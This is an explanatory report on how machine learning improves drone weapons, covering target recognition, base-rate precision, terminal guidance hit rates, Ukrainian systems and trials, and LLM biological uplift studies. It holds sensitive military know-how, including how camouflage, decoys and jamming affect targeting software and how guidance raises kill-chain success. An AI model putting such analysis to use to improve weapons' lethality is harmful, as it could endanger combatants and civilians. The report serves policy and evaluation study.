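# How machine learning strengthens physical weapons, and the efforts to limit it

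## What machine learning adds to a weapon, and how the gain is measured

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Armed forces now use it in physical weapons and the systems around them to identify vehicles in drone footage, keep a small aircraft on course towards a target after the radio link fails, coordinate groups of aircraft and propose targets to commanders. The explosive and the motor are usually the same as before, but machine learning changes how often a weapon reaches its intended target, and how many people and how much training that takes.

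Most public debate about AI and weapons has concerned a different danger, that a chatbot might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Chatbots run on text models (also called large language models), which developers train mainly on text and which answer in text. A drone's targeting software shares some mathematics with a chatbot but little else. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the label has become an obstacle because the military systems that carry it differ so much that a sound criticism of one often fails for another. They want writers and regulators to name the system they mean.

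### Training a model and running it

A trained model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To set them, a developer feeds in an example, such as a photograph in which a person has drawn a box around each tank, compares the model's output with the boxes, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of photographs, the model also works, more or less, on pictures outside the training set. Running the trained model takes far less computation than training it, because the parameters stay fixed and the model computes labels and positions for a new image in one pass. A developer can therefore train once, on rented machines, and copy the result onto ten thousand drones.

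The hardware needed to run a model depends mostly on its number of parameters. At one byte each, five million parameters fill 5 megabytes, while 500 billion fill 500 gigabytes and have to be spread over a group of specialised chips. Several published text models are larger than that, and a text model repeats its arithmetic for every fragment of a word it produces. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Ukrainian forces running models with millions of parameters on the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer about 14 times less powerful than the company's H200 data-centre chip. Gupta and Reddie estimate that these models are roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest text models. That figure is imprecise, since some text models are small enough to run on a phone, but the ones that do well on virology tests are far larger.

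A vision model can be this small because its job is narrow. It has to distinguish perhaps a dozen kinds of object in a camera image, while a text model has to handle questions about anything. The vision model also has to run on the drone, because a flying weapon needs a new result many times a second and electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving radio links, satellite navigation and sensors) could cut its radio link to a distant data centre.

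Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, partly from their own battlefield footage, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They keep both small so that cheap chips can run the models and engineers can retrain them quickly when conditions change. The retraining has to continue, because accuracy falls without it. Training runs of this size also fall far below any compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model.

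### Uplift

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with a technology than without it. Measuring it requires deciding who the actor is, what that actor has in the comparison case, and what counts as success. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets all three in advance for text models. The actor is a non-expert, usually someone with about one college course in the relevant science. In the comparison case, the actor has public tools such as a search engine. Success is a written plan, graded by experts, for an attack that would cause at least 100 casualties.

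Others use "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper from a workshop on technical AI governance, RAND researchers count any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute has reserved the term for help with harmful tasks. OpenAI has at times used it for the improvement of one model version over the previous one, with no human user involved.

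The measured gain from a model can depend on what it is compared with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether the AI developer's model Beam gave novices more help in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus than Kimi K3, an existing model that anyone can download. This comparison is useful for deciding whether a release adds to the risk, but it would show no difference if both models helped a great deal. It is therefore not enough to establish Reflection's conclusion that neither model offers material uplift. Reflection also reports that the study was small, contained a significant outlier and involved no laboratory work.

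The most careful evidence on text models comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work alone through five tasks. Together the tasks model building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading text models of the time, with the filters against dangerous answers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

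The team's preregistered measure of success was completion of the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with text models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

This is weaker evidence of no effect than it looks. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the text-model group to finish, but so few in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that text models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a modest reduction in success, no effect, or an increase to about two and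 a half times the rate without the models. The models tested also date from mid-2025. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, put the trial's cost at $1.9 million and left open whether such trials understate or overstate the real-world effect.

Models of the same generation made a large difference on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with text models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, across eight sets of problems. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

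The results for each laboratory step help explain the contrast. Hong and colleagues recorded 22 steps, and at 21 of them more people from the text-model group succeeded. That group also did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of significance). But very few people in either group finished assembling the DNA or producing the virus, so help with the earlier steps hardly showed in the final count. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a paper on the design of such studies, recommends recording success at each stage of a procedure instead of only at the end. Gupta and colleagues likewise have experts grade every element of an attack plan as well as the whole.

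### The kill chain as a product

A weapon's path to its target is also a series of steps, each of which can fail. Military writers call it the kill chain. In a simple version the weapon and its crew have to detect the target, identify it, hit it and damage it, and the chance of doing all this is the product of the separate chances:

P(success) = P(detect) × P(identify) × P(hit) × P(damage)

Each factor is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones went well. The table works through one example.

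| | Detect | Identify | Hit | Damage | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 3.6% |
| Better guidance | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Better detection | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 5.4% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 27% |

At the starting point, a crew needs about 28 attempts for each success. Better guidance reduces that to between five and six, while better detection alone reduces it only to 18 or 19. The values for detection, identification and damage are illustrative. The two hit rates are the midpoints of ranges that CSIS gives for Ukrainian drones without navigation software (10 to 20%) and with it (70 to 80%). Those ranges come from interviews with officials and manufacturers and may already include some failures at other steps.

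Multiplying any one factor in the table by some number multiplies the whole chain by the same number, and no factor can rise above 1. Raising detection from 0.6 can therefore improve the chain by at most 1.67 times, while raising a hit rate of 0.15 can improve it by up to 6.7 times. Uplift depends on which step was weakest before the software was added, so a large gain in a model's accuracy on test images can make little difference in the field.

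The same software helps some forces more than others. A force whose missiles already hit nine times in ten can increase its hits by at most 11% through better guidance. A crew with cheap drones, a week's practice and an enemy who jams its radio has far more to gain, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Priorities also shift after each improvement. Once the hit rate reaches 0.75, raising detection from 0.6 to 0.9 adds nine percentage points to the chain's overall success rate, compared with less than two before. The biggest remaining loss is then at the damage step, which depends mostly on the warhead.

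The formula covers only attempts against real targets, so it has no term for a strike on a farm vehicle that the software or the crew mistook for a rocket launcher. The table counts such a strike as one more identification failure, which leaves out the harm to the people in the vehicle. The factors also change as the opponent responds. Much of the gain from guidance software comes from restoring a hit rate that jamming had lowered, and better camouflage can lower the detection rate in turn.

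A trial like that of Hong and colleagues could also be run on weapons. Researchers would randomly assign crews to drones with the software on or off, test them against the same targets and under the same jamming, and record every step. The figures CSIS reports from interviews have no such control group. Units that receive the new drones may also have better pilots or easier targets, and the figures cannot separate those effects from the software's.

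### Who chooses the target

A weapon can use a good deal of machine learning and still leave the choice of target to a person. Under remote control, a pilot steers the whole way. The typical example in Ukraine is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small aircraft that its pilot flies through its onboard camera, often into the target. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande note that most unmanned systems become useless when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link to the operator, and that a single FPV strike takes three to six people.

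In automated terminal guidance, a person picks the target on a screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone over the last stretch of flight. The person still decides to attack but may be unable to call the drone off, because the software is most useful once the drone has lost its link to the operator.

An autonomous weapon system goes further, because it selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. This is in substance the US Defense Department's definition, though Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no general agreement on the term. According to CSIS, Ukrainian sources often call any unmanned system autonomous. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded end-to-end autonomy, but in the same paper they call Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous. Both statements can be true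 if end-to-end autonomy means that a machine plans its own route and works out how to reach a goal, which is much harder than selecting and engaging a target. Bondar and Mande add that software directing many drones at once may select the targets, so a simple drone can be the final component of an autonomous system.

Weapons could select their own targets before they used machine learning. The British ALARM missile, which the Royal Air Force fired in the 1991 Gulf War, could climb, hang from a parachute until a radar below switched on, and then dive at it. The aircrew chose the area and the moment, and the missile compared the signals it received with stored descriptions of radar signals. This required no training on examples because engineers can describe a radar's signal in advance. A truck parked under trees emits no signal that distinctive, and it looks different from every angle and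 in every season. To select such targets by itself, a weapon needs a model trained on pictures of them.

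## Finding and recognising targets in sensor data

Automatic target recognition is software that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data, such as a truck among trees. It covers the detection and identification steps of the kill chain, and it can miss a real target or flag something that is not a target.

### From sensor to alert

The software uses the light an ordinary camera records, the heat an infrared camera records, or the echoes of a radar's radio pulses. For sound, software first turns a microphone recording into a spectrogram, a picture that plots pitch against time. A model much like those that find tanks in photographs can then learn to pick out the sound of a drone's engine.

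A trained model, called the detector, then proposes objects. For each one it outputs a position (usually a rectangle in the image), a label such as "tank" or "car", and a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means a more likely detection, but a score of 0.9 does not mean that the detector is right nine times in ten, especially on images unlike those it was trained on. Someone has to choose a cut-off, and the system raises an alert only for objects that score above it.

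In CSIS's account of Ukrainian systems, the next step is tracking, in which software links detections in successive video frames to follow an object and project where it will be. Tracking also filters out some false alarms, because a shadow that looks like a vehicle in one frame often doesn't in the next. This matters because, at 30 frames a second, a detector that raised a false alarm in one frame out of a thousand would produce 108 an hour.

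Last, the system combines reports from different sensors. Ukraine's Defence Ministry does this with Delta, a shared digital map that brings together drone and satellite imagery, sound detections and text reports. Unit commanders can open it on a phone or tablet.

### Precision, recall and rare targets

Recall is the share of real targets that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that the system flags. People easily mistake a low false-alarm rate for high precision, and the mistake is worst when real targets are rare.

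Suppose that 10,000 vehicles pass through an area and 100 of them are military. A detector with 95% recall flags 95 of the 100. If its false-alarm rate is 2%, it also flags 198 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles. Of its 293 alerts, 95 are correct, so its precision is 32%. About two alerts in three point at a civilian vehicle, even though the detector classified 98% of all the vehicles correctly. (A detector that never flagged anything would have got 99% right.) In general:

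precision = (recall × share of targets) / (recall × share of targets + false-alarm rate × share of non-targets)

The share of vehicles that are targets depends on the location, not the software. If 5,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were military, the same detector at the same setting would flag 4,750 of them and 100 civilian ones, and its precision would be 98%. A detector that performs well near a front line that civilians have left can therefore perform badly on a highway behind it. Ukraine's drones fly over such highways. According to *Zebra Trucks*, a 2026 report by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Ukraine's recent campaign against Russian supplies has included destroying trucks on roads that military and civilian vehicles share.

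The effect of rarity also appears in real data. *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection* (2026) compares programs that search drone imagery for a small anti-personnel mine. Over the full survey area, the methods separated mines from background well by a common measure that ignores rarity, but all had low average precision, which summarises precision at all levels of recall. Many false alarms came from other objects on the ground, including markers that surveyors lay out to align their maps.

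Moving the cut-off reduces one type of error but increases the other. The middle row of the table is the example above, and the other two rows are invented but plausible settings for the same detector.

| Cut-off | Recall | False-alarm rate | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | 99 | 990 | 9% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
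| High | 80% | 0.2% | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The best cut-off depends on what happens after the alert. An analyst who checks every alert against other imagery may prefer the low cut-off, since a false alarm takes only a few seconds to dismiss and a missed rocket launcher may lead to deaths. At the same cut-off, a weapon that attacks without a check would attack ten civilian vehicles for every military one. Even at the high cut-off, one attack in five would be on a civilian vehicle.

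A second sensor can improve on any of these rows. If another detector has the same 95% recall and 2% false-alarm rate but works from different data, and the system raises an alert only when both detectors flag a vehicle, recall falls to 90%. The false-alarm rate falls to 0.04%, or four civilian vehicles, and precision rises to 96%. These figures assume that the detectors make errors independently. Two cameras viewing the same wooden mock-up, or looking through the same fog, will tend to make errors together, so the real gain is smaller. A heat sensor or a microphone has different weaknesses from a camera, so it adds more than another camera would.

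### Range, speed and sound in Ukraine

CSIS reports that a drone's onboard software, which could once recognise a target from 300 metres away, can now do so from an average of about 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. The extra distance lets the drone lock on before it enters the 200 to 300 metres that portable jammers usually cover.

Like the hit rates in the same study, these figures come from interviews, many of them with people who sell or buy the systems, and not from a controlled test. They also come without recall and false-alarm rates at each distance, which makes the ranges hard to interpret, because lowering a detector's cut-off would by itself make it respond from further away. Detection gets harder with distance because the target fills fewer pixels. With the same camera, a vehicle that fills 100 by 100 pixels at 300 metres fills 30 by 30 at 1 km and 15 by 15 at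 2 km. Sharper cameras and zoom lenses recover some of these pixels, so part of the gain in range probably comes from the optics.

One product in the study is a module from the Ukrainian company ZIR System, about the size of a bar of soap, that fits many kinds of strike drone. Its software learned from open-source data to distinguish infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, and it locks on from 1 km. As the base-rate example shows, including civilian cars among the labels is sensible, because a detector with a minivan category can label a minivan as something other than a truck.

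Software also searches the video that drones send back. Interfax-Ukraine's *Українські оборонні компанії тренуватимуть власний ШІ на платформі Avengers Labs* reports a Defence Ministry statement that the ministry's detection system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time, by day and by night. The 70% is the system's recall, the share of targets it finds. Recall does not count false alarms, so a system that flagged every object in every video would reach 100%. Calculating recall also requires knowing how many targets the videos contained. That number probably came from human analysts, in which case the 70% does not account for targets that both the analysts and the software missed.

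The ministry also says that the software saves analysts up to 90% of the time they spend looking for signs of the enemy in photos and videos, and that a person still decides on each strike, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's report *The Ministry of Defense stated that AI saves up to 90%*. That saving is plausible even if the software's precision is mediocre. Most drone video shows empty fields, so software that only sorted streams by how much was happening in them would already save analysts many hours. CSIS reports that the ministry's tools sort streams this way, and that they reserve the more demanding automatic analysis of recorded video for the footage people find hardest, such as low-resolution pictures from high altitude.

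Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, listens for drones and missiles that fly too low for radar to detect reliably. According to CSIS, each station costs about $500, the network covers some 20,000 square kilometres, and it can detect drones at up to 4.8 km and cruise missiles at up to 6.9 km. A model first separates possible threats from cars, birds and people, then identifies the type of aircraft. Detections usually reach Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, within 12 seconds. When several stations hear the same aircraft, it can be located where the directions they report cross. The microphones emit no signal that Russian forces could home in on, so Ukraine can keep many radars switched off until Zvook raises an alert.

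CSIS also reports a 1.6% false-positive rate for Zvook but doesn't say who measured it or how. The figure could mean that 1.6% of alerts are false, which would be excellent. It could also mean that 1.6% of harmless sounds set off an alert, in which case a station that hears a thousand harmless sounds for each drone would produce 16 false alerts for every real one. Ukraine relies on Zvook to decide when to switch on its radars, which suggests the first meaning or something close to it.

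### Tests on unfamiliar imagery

Published tests with error rates show weaker performance than the interviews suggest. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested how well detectors that anyone can download work on military footage. The study used 3,316 video frames that a European defence consortium had filmed in France and Norway. They show tanks, armoured vehicles, civilian cars and people, some partly hidden by trees or rain. The footage is not public, so none of the models could have been trained on it.

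The team scored each model by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. In the more lenient version, a detection counts if the model's rectangle and the hand-drawn one overlap by at least half of their combined area. The best model reached 29.3%. In a stricter version that also requires closer overlaps, no model reached 10% on small objects filmed from the air, which is the usual view of a reconnaissance drone. The task was easier than a real one because the models only had to find "persons" and "vehicles" and did not have to tell a tank from a van.

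More training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities raised the best lenient score on the aerial videos from 18.7% to 27.1%, but lowered the best score on ground-level videos from 29.7% to 21.9%. Liezenga and colleagues note that some errors would not matter in use, such as a rectangle that leaves out a tank's gun barrel. All the aerial footage came from the French site and all the ground footage from the Norwegian one, so the test cannot separate the effects of viewpoint and place. The team concluded that training on military imagery is still crucial. Its results do not conflict with what ZIR reports, since "open-source data" in Ukraine can include combat footage from social media, which resembles what the drones will film much more than pictures of city traffic do.

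Domain shift is a difference between training data and conditions of use that lowers a model's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios*, Silva (2026) tested four model designs on 84,835 vehicle images from seven Brazilian datasets and found that the type of imagery affected the results more than the model design did. The images were civilian and the tasks were simple, such as identifying whether the camera shows a vehicle's front or rear.

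Infrared helps at night but does not remove the problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes large shifts within and between collections of infrared drone images, caused by differences in weather, time of day, location, altitude and sensor. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow and dense cities among the conditions that still degrade recognition in Ukraine. Radar and microphones can help, but they also have limits.

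In 2022, the volunteers who later became the Avengers team of Ukraine's Defence Ministry trained models on video from fixed roadside cameras to follow Russian columns. The models became much less useful when Russian forces withdrew from the north and stopped driving freely along the roads. The footage now came from drones, with different angles, resolutions and object sizes, so the team had to build new datasets to handle this domain shift.

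Such failures can be hard to notice because a detector returns labels and scores, with no error message, even for a picture unlike anything in its training set. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer may train a model on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment fits the model more closely to Europe, and its performance can fall in the tropics even though the training data included tropical scenes. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, draws on experience with driverless cars in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* (2026). She argues that real-world testing is essential for uncovering hidden failures and that relying on simulation alone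 could be catastrophic for weapons.

### Camouflage and decoys

An enemy can also cause domain shift on purpose. Camouflage lowers recall by making real targets look unfamiliar to the model, and decoys lower precision because the model mistakes them for targets.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured the first effect in one laboratory test, reported in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles. Its average precision, in the strict form, was 86.6 out of 100 on new pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on pictures of the same seven types under camouflage. Most of the pictures were close-ups from the ground in which a person could plainly see a vehicle, so the difficulty was mainly in naming the type. A drone at 1 km would have the harder task of detecting the vehicle at all, and the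 drop there could be larger. However, the test was small, with one detector and 303 camouflaged pictures from the web, and no army at war would accept a training set that, like this one, contained no camouflage.

There is less evidence from the field. In 2026 Russian forces began painting bold black-and-white stripes on trucks, and experts told RFE/RL that the aim was to confuse the software on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said that the paint makes a truck look unlike the images a classifier trained on, though a person can still recognise it easily. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy agreed that patterns missing from the training data would affect a detector. Neither had measured the effect on a real drone. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models had difficulty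 recognising a plane with tyres on its wings.

De Cubber also explained why developers cannot simply make their detectors more flexible. He said a detector that has learned to recognise military buses should not extend the category to school buses. Software loose enough to classify a zebra-striped truck as military without training on one may also accept an unusually painted delivery lorry. This is the same cut-off problem, and only examples of the new pattern or another kind of sensor can ease it.

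In one study, CSIS lists as a key finding that AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. In the same study's section on current challenges, however, it names decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for target recognition, and says that inflatable tanks and false artillery positions confuse both algorithms and human operators.

Software may be better than people at spotting some decoys but not others. If a developer has collected pictures of a particular inflatable tank and labelled them as fakes, a model trained on them may well detect patterns that a tired operator misses. Infrared cameras can also help. Skydio, an American drone maker, told CSIS that its X10D drone measures surface temperature, which lets operators judge whether a vehicle has run recently. An inflatable decoy without a heater won't show the heat of an engine. If a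 decoy is new to the model and produces the same sensor data as a real vehicle, there is no reason to expect the software to do better than a person, and it has less common sense.

In 2020, the organisers of a US exercise called Scarlet Dragon used an algorithm and commercial satellite imagery to identify an inflatable tank standing in the open on a base in North Carolina, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. This was a success for the exercise because the inflatable stood in for a real tank, but it also means that the algorithm treated an inflatable as a tank.

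Recent incidents in the war in Ukraine provide little evidence on whether decoys fool targeting software. In January 2026 Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, struck what looked like an F-16 fighter at a Ukrainian airfield and later admitted that it was a mock-up. Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* (2026) reported that the drone's video showed drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape. A crew may well have chosen the target by eye, so the strike is evidence that decoys still work on people, but not much evidence about software. Russian troops have since placed uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns along supply roads, probably to distract drones with machine vision, but UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* notes that no reliable data exist on whether this works. Even Édouard Maurin, whose company develops decoys,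 writes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) that their effect on automated classifiers is his proposal, "not an observed result".

There is therefore little evidence that these systems can generally tell decoys from real targets, beyond what developers told CSIS. There are also no good field measurements showing that cheap decoys reliably defeat them. The camouflage test and the results on unfamiliar footage make it likely that a new disguise works for a while, and that how long depends on how fast the other side can retrain its systems.

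### Why the retraining has to continue

Humphreys expects each paint scheme to work only for a short time. Once developers have retrained a classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, the stripes stop helping, and the trucks' owner can change the pattern and start the cycle again. Zebra stripes came first, and by the time RFE/RL published its report, pictures had also appeared of a Russian truck with a swirling pattern. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation programme, said both sides were adapting continuously but declined to give details.

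The speed of the cycle depends on how quickly a force can collect and label examples. CSIS reports that the Zvook team needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of drone, and then updates every station remotely. For images, labelling by hand takes the most work, and the Defence Ministry relied on volunteers and private companies to do it.

Ukraine has far more raw drone footage than labelled footage. It collected about 228 years of drone video in 2024, or roughly two million hours, according to an analyst cited in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026). Interfax-Ukraine reports that the ministry's labelled dataset has 5 million frames, or about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so nobody needs to label them all, but someone has to prepare footage before it can be used for training.

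Developers also need new data for testing. The Avengers team keeps a separate validation set that shares no content with the training data. For a given Russian tank, it includes different colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets. Without such a set, a model could score well by memorising its training pictures, and its developers would learn of the failure only at the front. The set needs updating too, because tests on last year's camouflage will not reveal a weakness to this year's.

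Battlefield footage is biased because crews film what they have found, so it contains few images of the most effective disguises. Retraining on this footage will tend to improve a model where it is already fairly good, unless analysts search old video for targets that everyone missed.

This has made access to fresh footage valuable. Ukraine's ministry now lets domestic defence companies train models on its dataset inside a protected platform, and says that private firms could not assemble a collection of that size and quality themselves. Partner countries can join, and Ukraine has offered its footage to Britain. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence is set to use 500,000 hours of video from the war to train drones. An armed group without such a partner can still download public detectors, but the European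 test indicates that these work poorly on military targets without further training. Combat videos on social media narrow that gap, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

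## Guiding a weapon over the last stretch of its flight

Even after a crew finds a real target, most attempts to hit it with a small remotely flown drone fail. Ukrainian officers and manufacturers say that terminal guidance software has raised the hit rate severalfold.

### How a drone loses its pilot

An FPV pilot depends on two radio links, one carrying video from the drone and the other carrying steering commands to it. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and the drone can follow the commands only while they are strong enough to stand out from that noise. The pilot may be several kilometres away while the jammer is often next to the target, so the commands get weaker and the noise gets stronger as the drone approaches. At 100 km/h, a drone needs about 11 seconds to cross the last 300 metres, which portable jammers usually cover. If the pilot can't steer then, a gust of wind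 or a turn by the target can make the drone miss.

Drones also miss for reasons other than enemy jamming. As a drone descends, hills and buildings can block the signal between it and the pilot. CSIS also reports delays of two to three seconds on the link, during which a lorry at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukraine's own jamming frequently disrupts its drones.

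Lock-on software takes over before the link fails and steers the drone to the object the pilot has marked. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, the pilot can still make small corrections while the link lasts, according to CSIS.

A module from The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, uses one algorithm to find the marked object in each new video frame and a second to convert its position in the picture into steering. If the object drifts left, the drone turns left. Both algorithms run on the drone, so jamming the pilot's commands doesn't interrupt them.

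Television-guided missiles such as the American Maverick could already follow a patch of contrast in a camera picture in the 1970s. These trackers can lose a lorry that drives into shade or behind trees, because the patch then looks different. A trained model can recognise the lorry again when it reappears. In June 2026 the Kyiv Independent listed this ability among the biggest changes in the software of Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law.

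### Drones per hit

CSIS gives hit rates of 10 to 20% for drones flown by hand and 70 to 80% for drones with navigation software. If every drone has the same chance p of hitting, independent of the others, one hit takes 1/p drones on average. At the midpoints of the two ranges, 15% and 75%, that is 6.7 drones and 1.3 drones. The people CSIS interviewed gave similar numbers, eight or nine drones per target without the software and one or two with it.

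Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, estimated that simple AI targeting adds about $150 to the cost of each drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025). The table assumes that a drone costs $500 without this targeting.

| | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Drones needed for a 90% chance of a hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot, manual control | 15% | 6.7 | 15 | $3,330 |
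| Skilled pilot, manual control | 40% | 2.5 | 5 | $1,250 |
| With software, at the claimed rate | 75% | 1.3 | 2 | $870 |
| With software, if four drones in ten never lock on | 45% | 2.2 | 4 | $1,440 |

At these prices the module makes a drone 30% more expensive, so it lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate by more than 30%, which for the typical pilot means from 15% to more than 19.5%. The claimed hit rate could therefore be badly exaggerated and the software would still be worth buying for most crews.

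The gain is smaller for good pilots. CSIS reports that most FPV missions succeed 10 to 15% of the time but that highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50%. A 75% success rate is five times the typical pilot's rate, but nearly twice that of a skilled pilot who starts at 40%. CSIS itself says strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits only a starting rate near 20%.

It is also unclear which drones the 70 to 80% figure covers. If it covers only drones that have locked on, it leaves out those that crash, lose their link early or never find the target. If, as in the last row of the table, four in ten drones fail before lock-on and 75% of the rest hit, the overall hit rate is 45%, and each hit costs less with a skilled pilot and no software. Failures before lock-on are a realistic worry. In the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here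 Yet* (2025), a Ukrainian manufacturer with almost two years of testing experience reports that crews struggle to bring quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target at all.

A hit guided by the software may do less damage than one guided by a good pilot. Operators told CSIS that current systems strike within a "reasonable impact radius", so a tank is likely to be hit, but not necessarily where it is most vulnerable. If the software halved the chance that a hit disables the target, a typical crew would still disable two and a half times as many targets per drone as it did without the software.

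### The Brave1 trial

In September 2026 Ukraine's Defence Ministry and Brave1 tested automatic guidance, using the same scenario and pass mark for every manufacturer. According to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and strike it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team needed two hits in up to three attempts. Six of the seven companies passed, and the ministry recommended them for procurement.

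A team passes if it hits twice in a row, or if it misses one of the first two attempts and hits on the third. With hit rate p, the chance of passing is therefore:

p² + 2p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

The table shows this chance for several hit rates. The last column gives the chance that at least six of the seven companies would pass if they all had that rate.

| True hit rate | One company passes | At least six of seven pass |
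|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% | about 3 in 10 million |
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 75% | 84% | 70% |
| 90% | 97% | 98.5% |

The result rules out the 15% hit rate that CSIS gives for typical manual flying, at least under the conditions of the test, but it can't establish the claimed 75%. If all the companies had the same hit rate, six passes out of seven would be compatible with any rate from about 45% to about 96%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A single company's pass is even weaker evidence for a buyer, since a drone that hits half the time passes half the time. Publishing the number of hits as well as the passes would narrow the range somewhat, but the sample would still be only 21 attempts at most.

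The test also differed from combat. The ministry's account mentions no jamming, camouflage or enemy fire, and the drones were multirotors with propellers larger than 10 inches and a payload of at least 2 kg, which is bigger than many FPV drones. Nobody flew the same course by hand for comparison. A good pilot might also pass on a quiet range with a clear signal, so the trial shows that the modules work but not how much they improve on a human pilot. It isn't clear how the ministry chose the seven companies. LB.ua, another Ukrainian news site, quotes the ministry as saying that more than 200 Ukrainian firms make AI drones. If companies volunteered, those that expected to pass were probably overrepresented.

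The trial is still the best public evidence on terminal guidance. In May 2025, the manufacturer cited in the Institute for the Study of War's assessment said that drones with machine vision had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Sixteen months later, six companies in the trial passed a test that required both abilities. Larger drones with better cameras may account for part of the improvement.

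### Reports from the front

The ministry announced alongside the trial that hits with AI-guided drones had risen tenfold since the start of 2026. The figure doesn't include misses, so launching ten times as many drones with the same hit rate would produce the same rise. The starting point was also probably low. CSIS reports that in 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it made or ordered that year.

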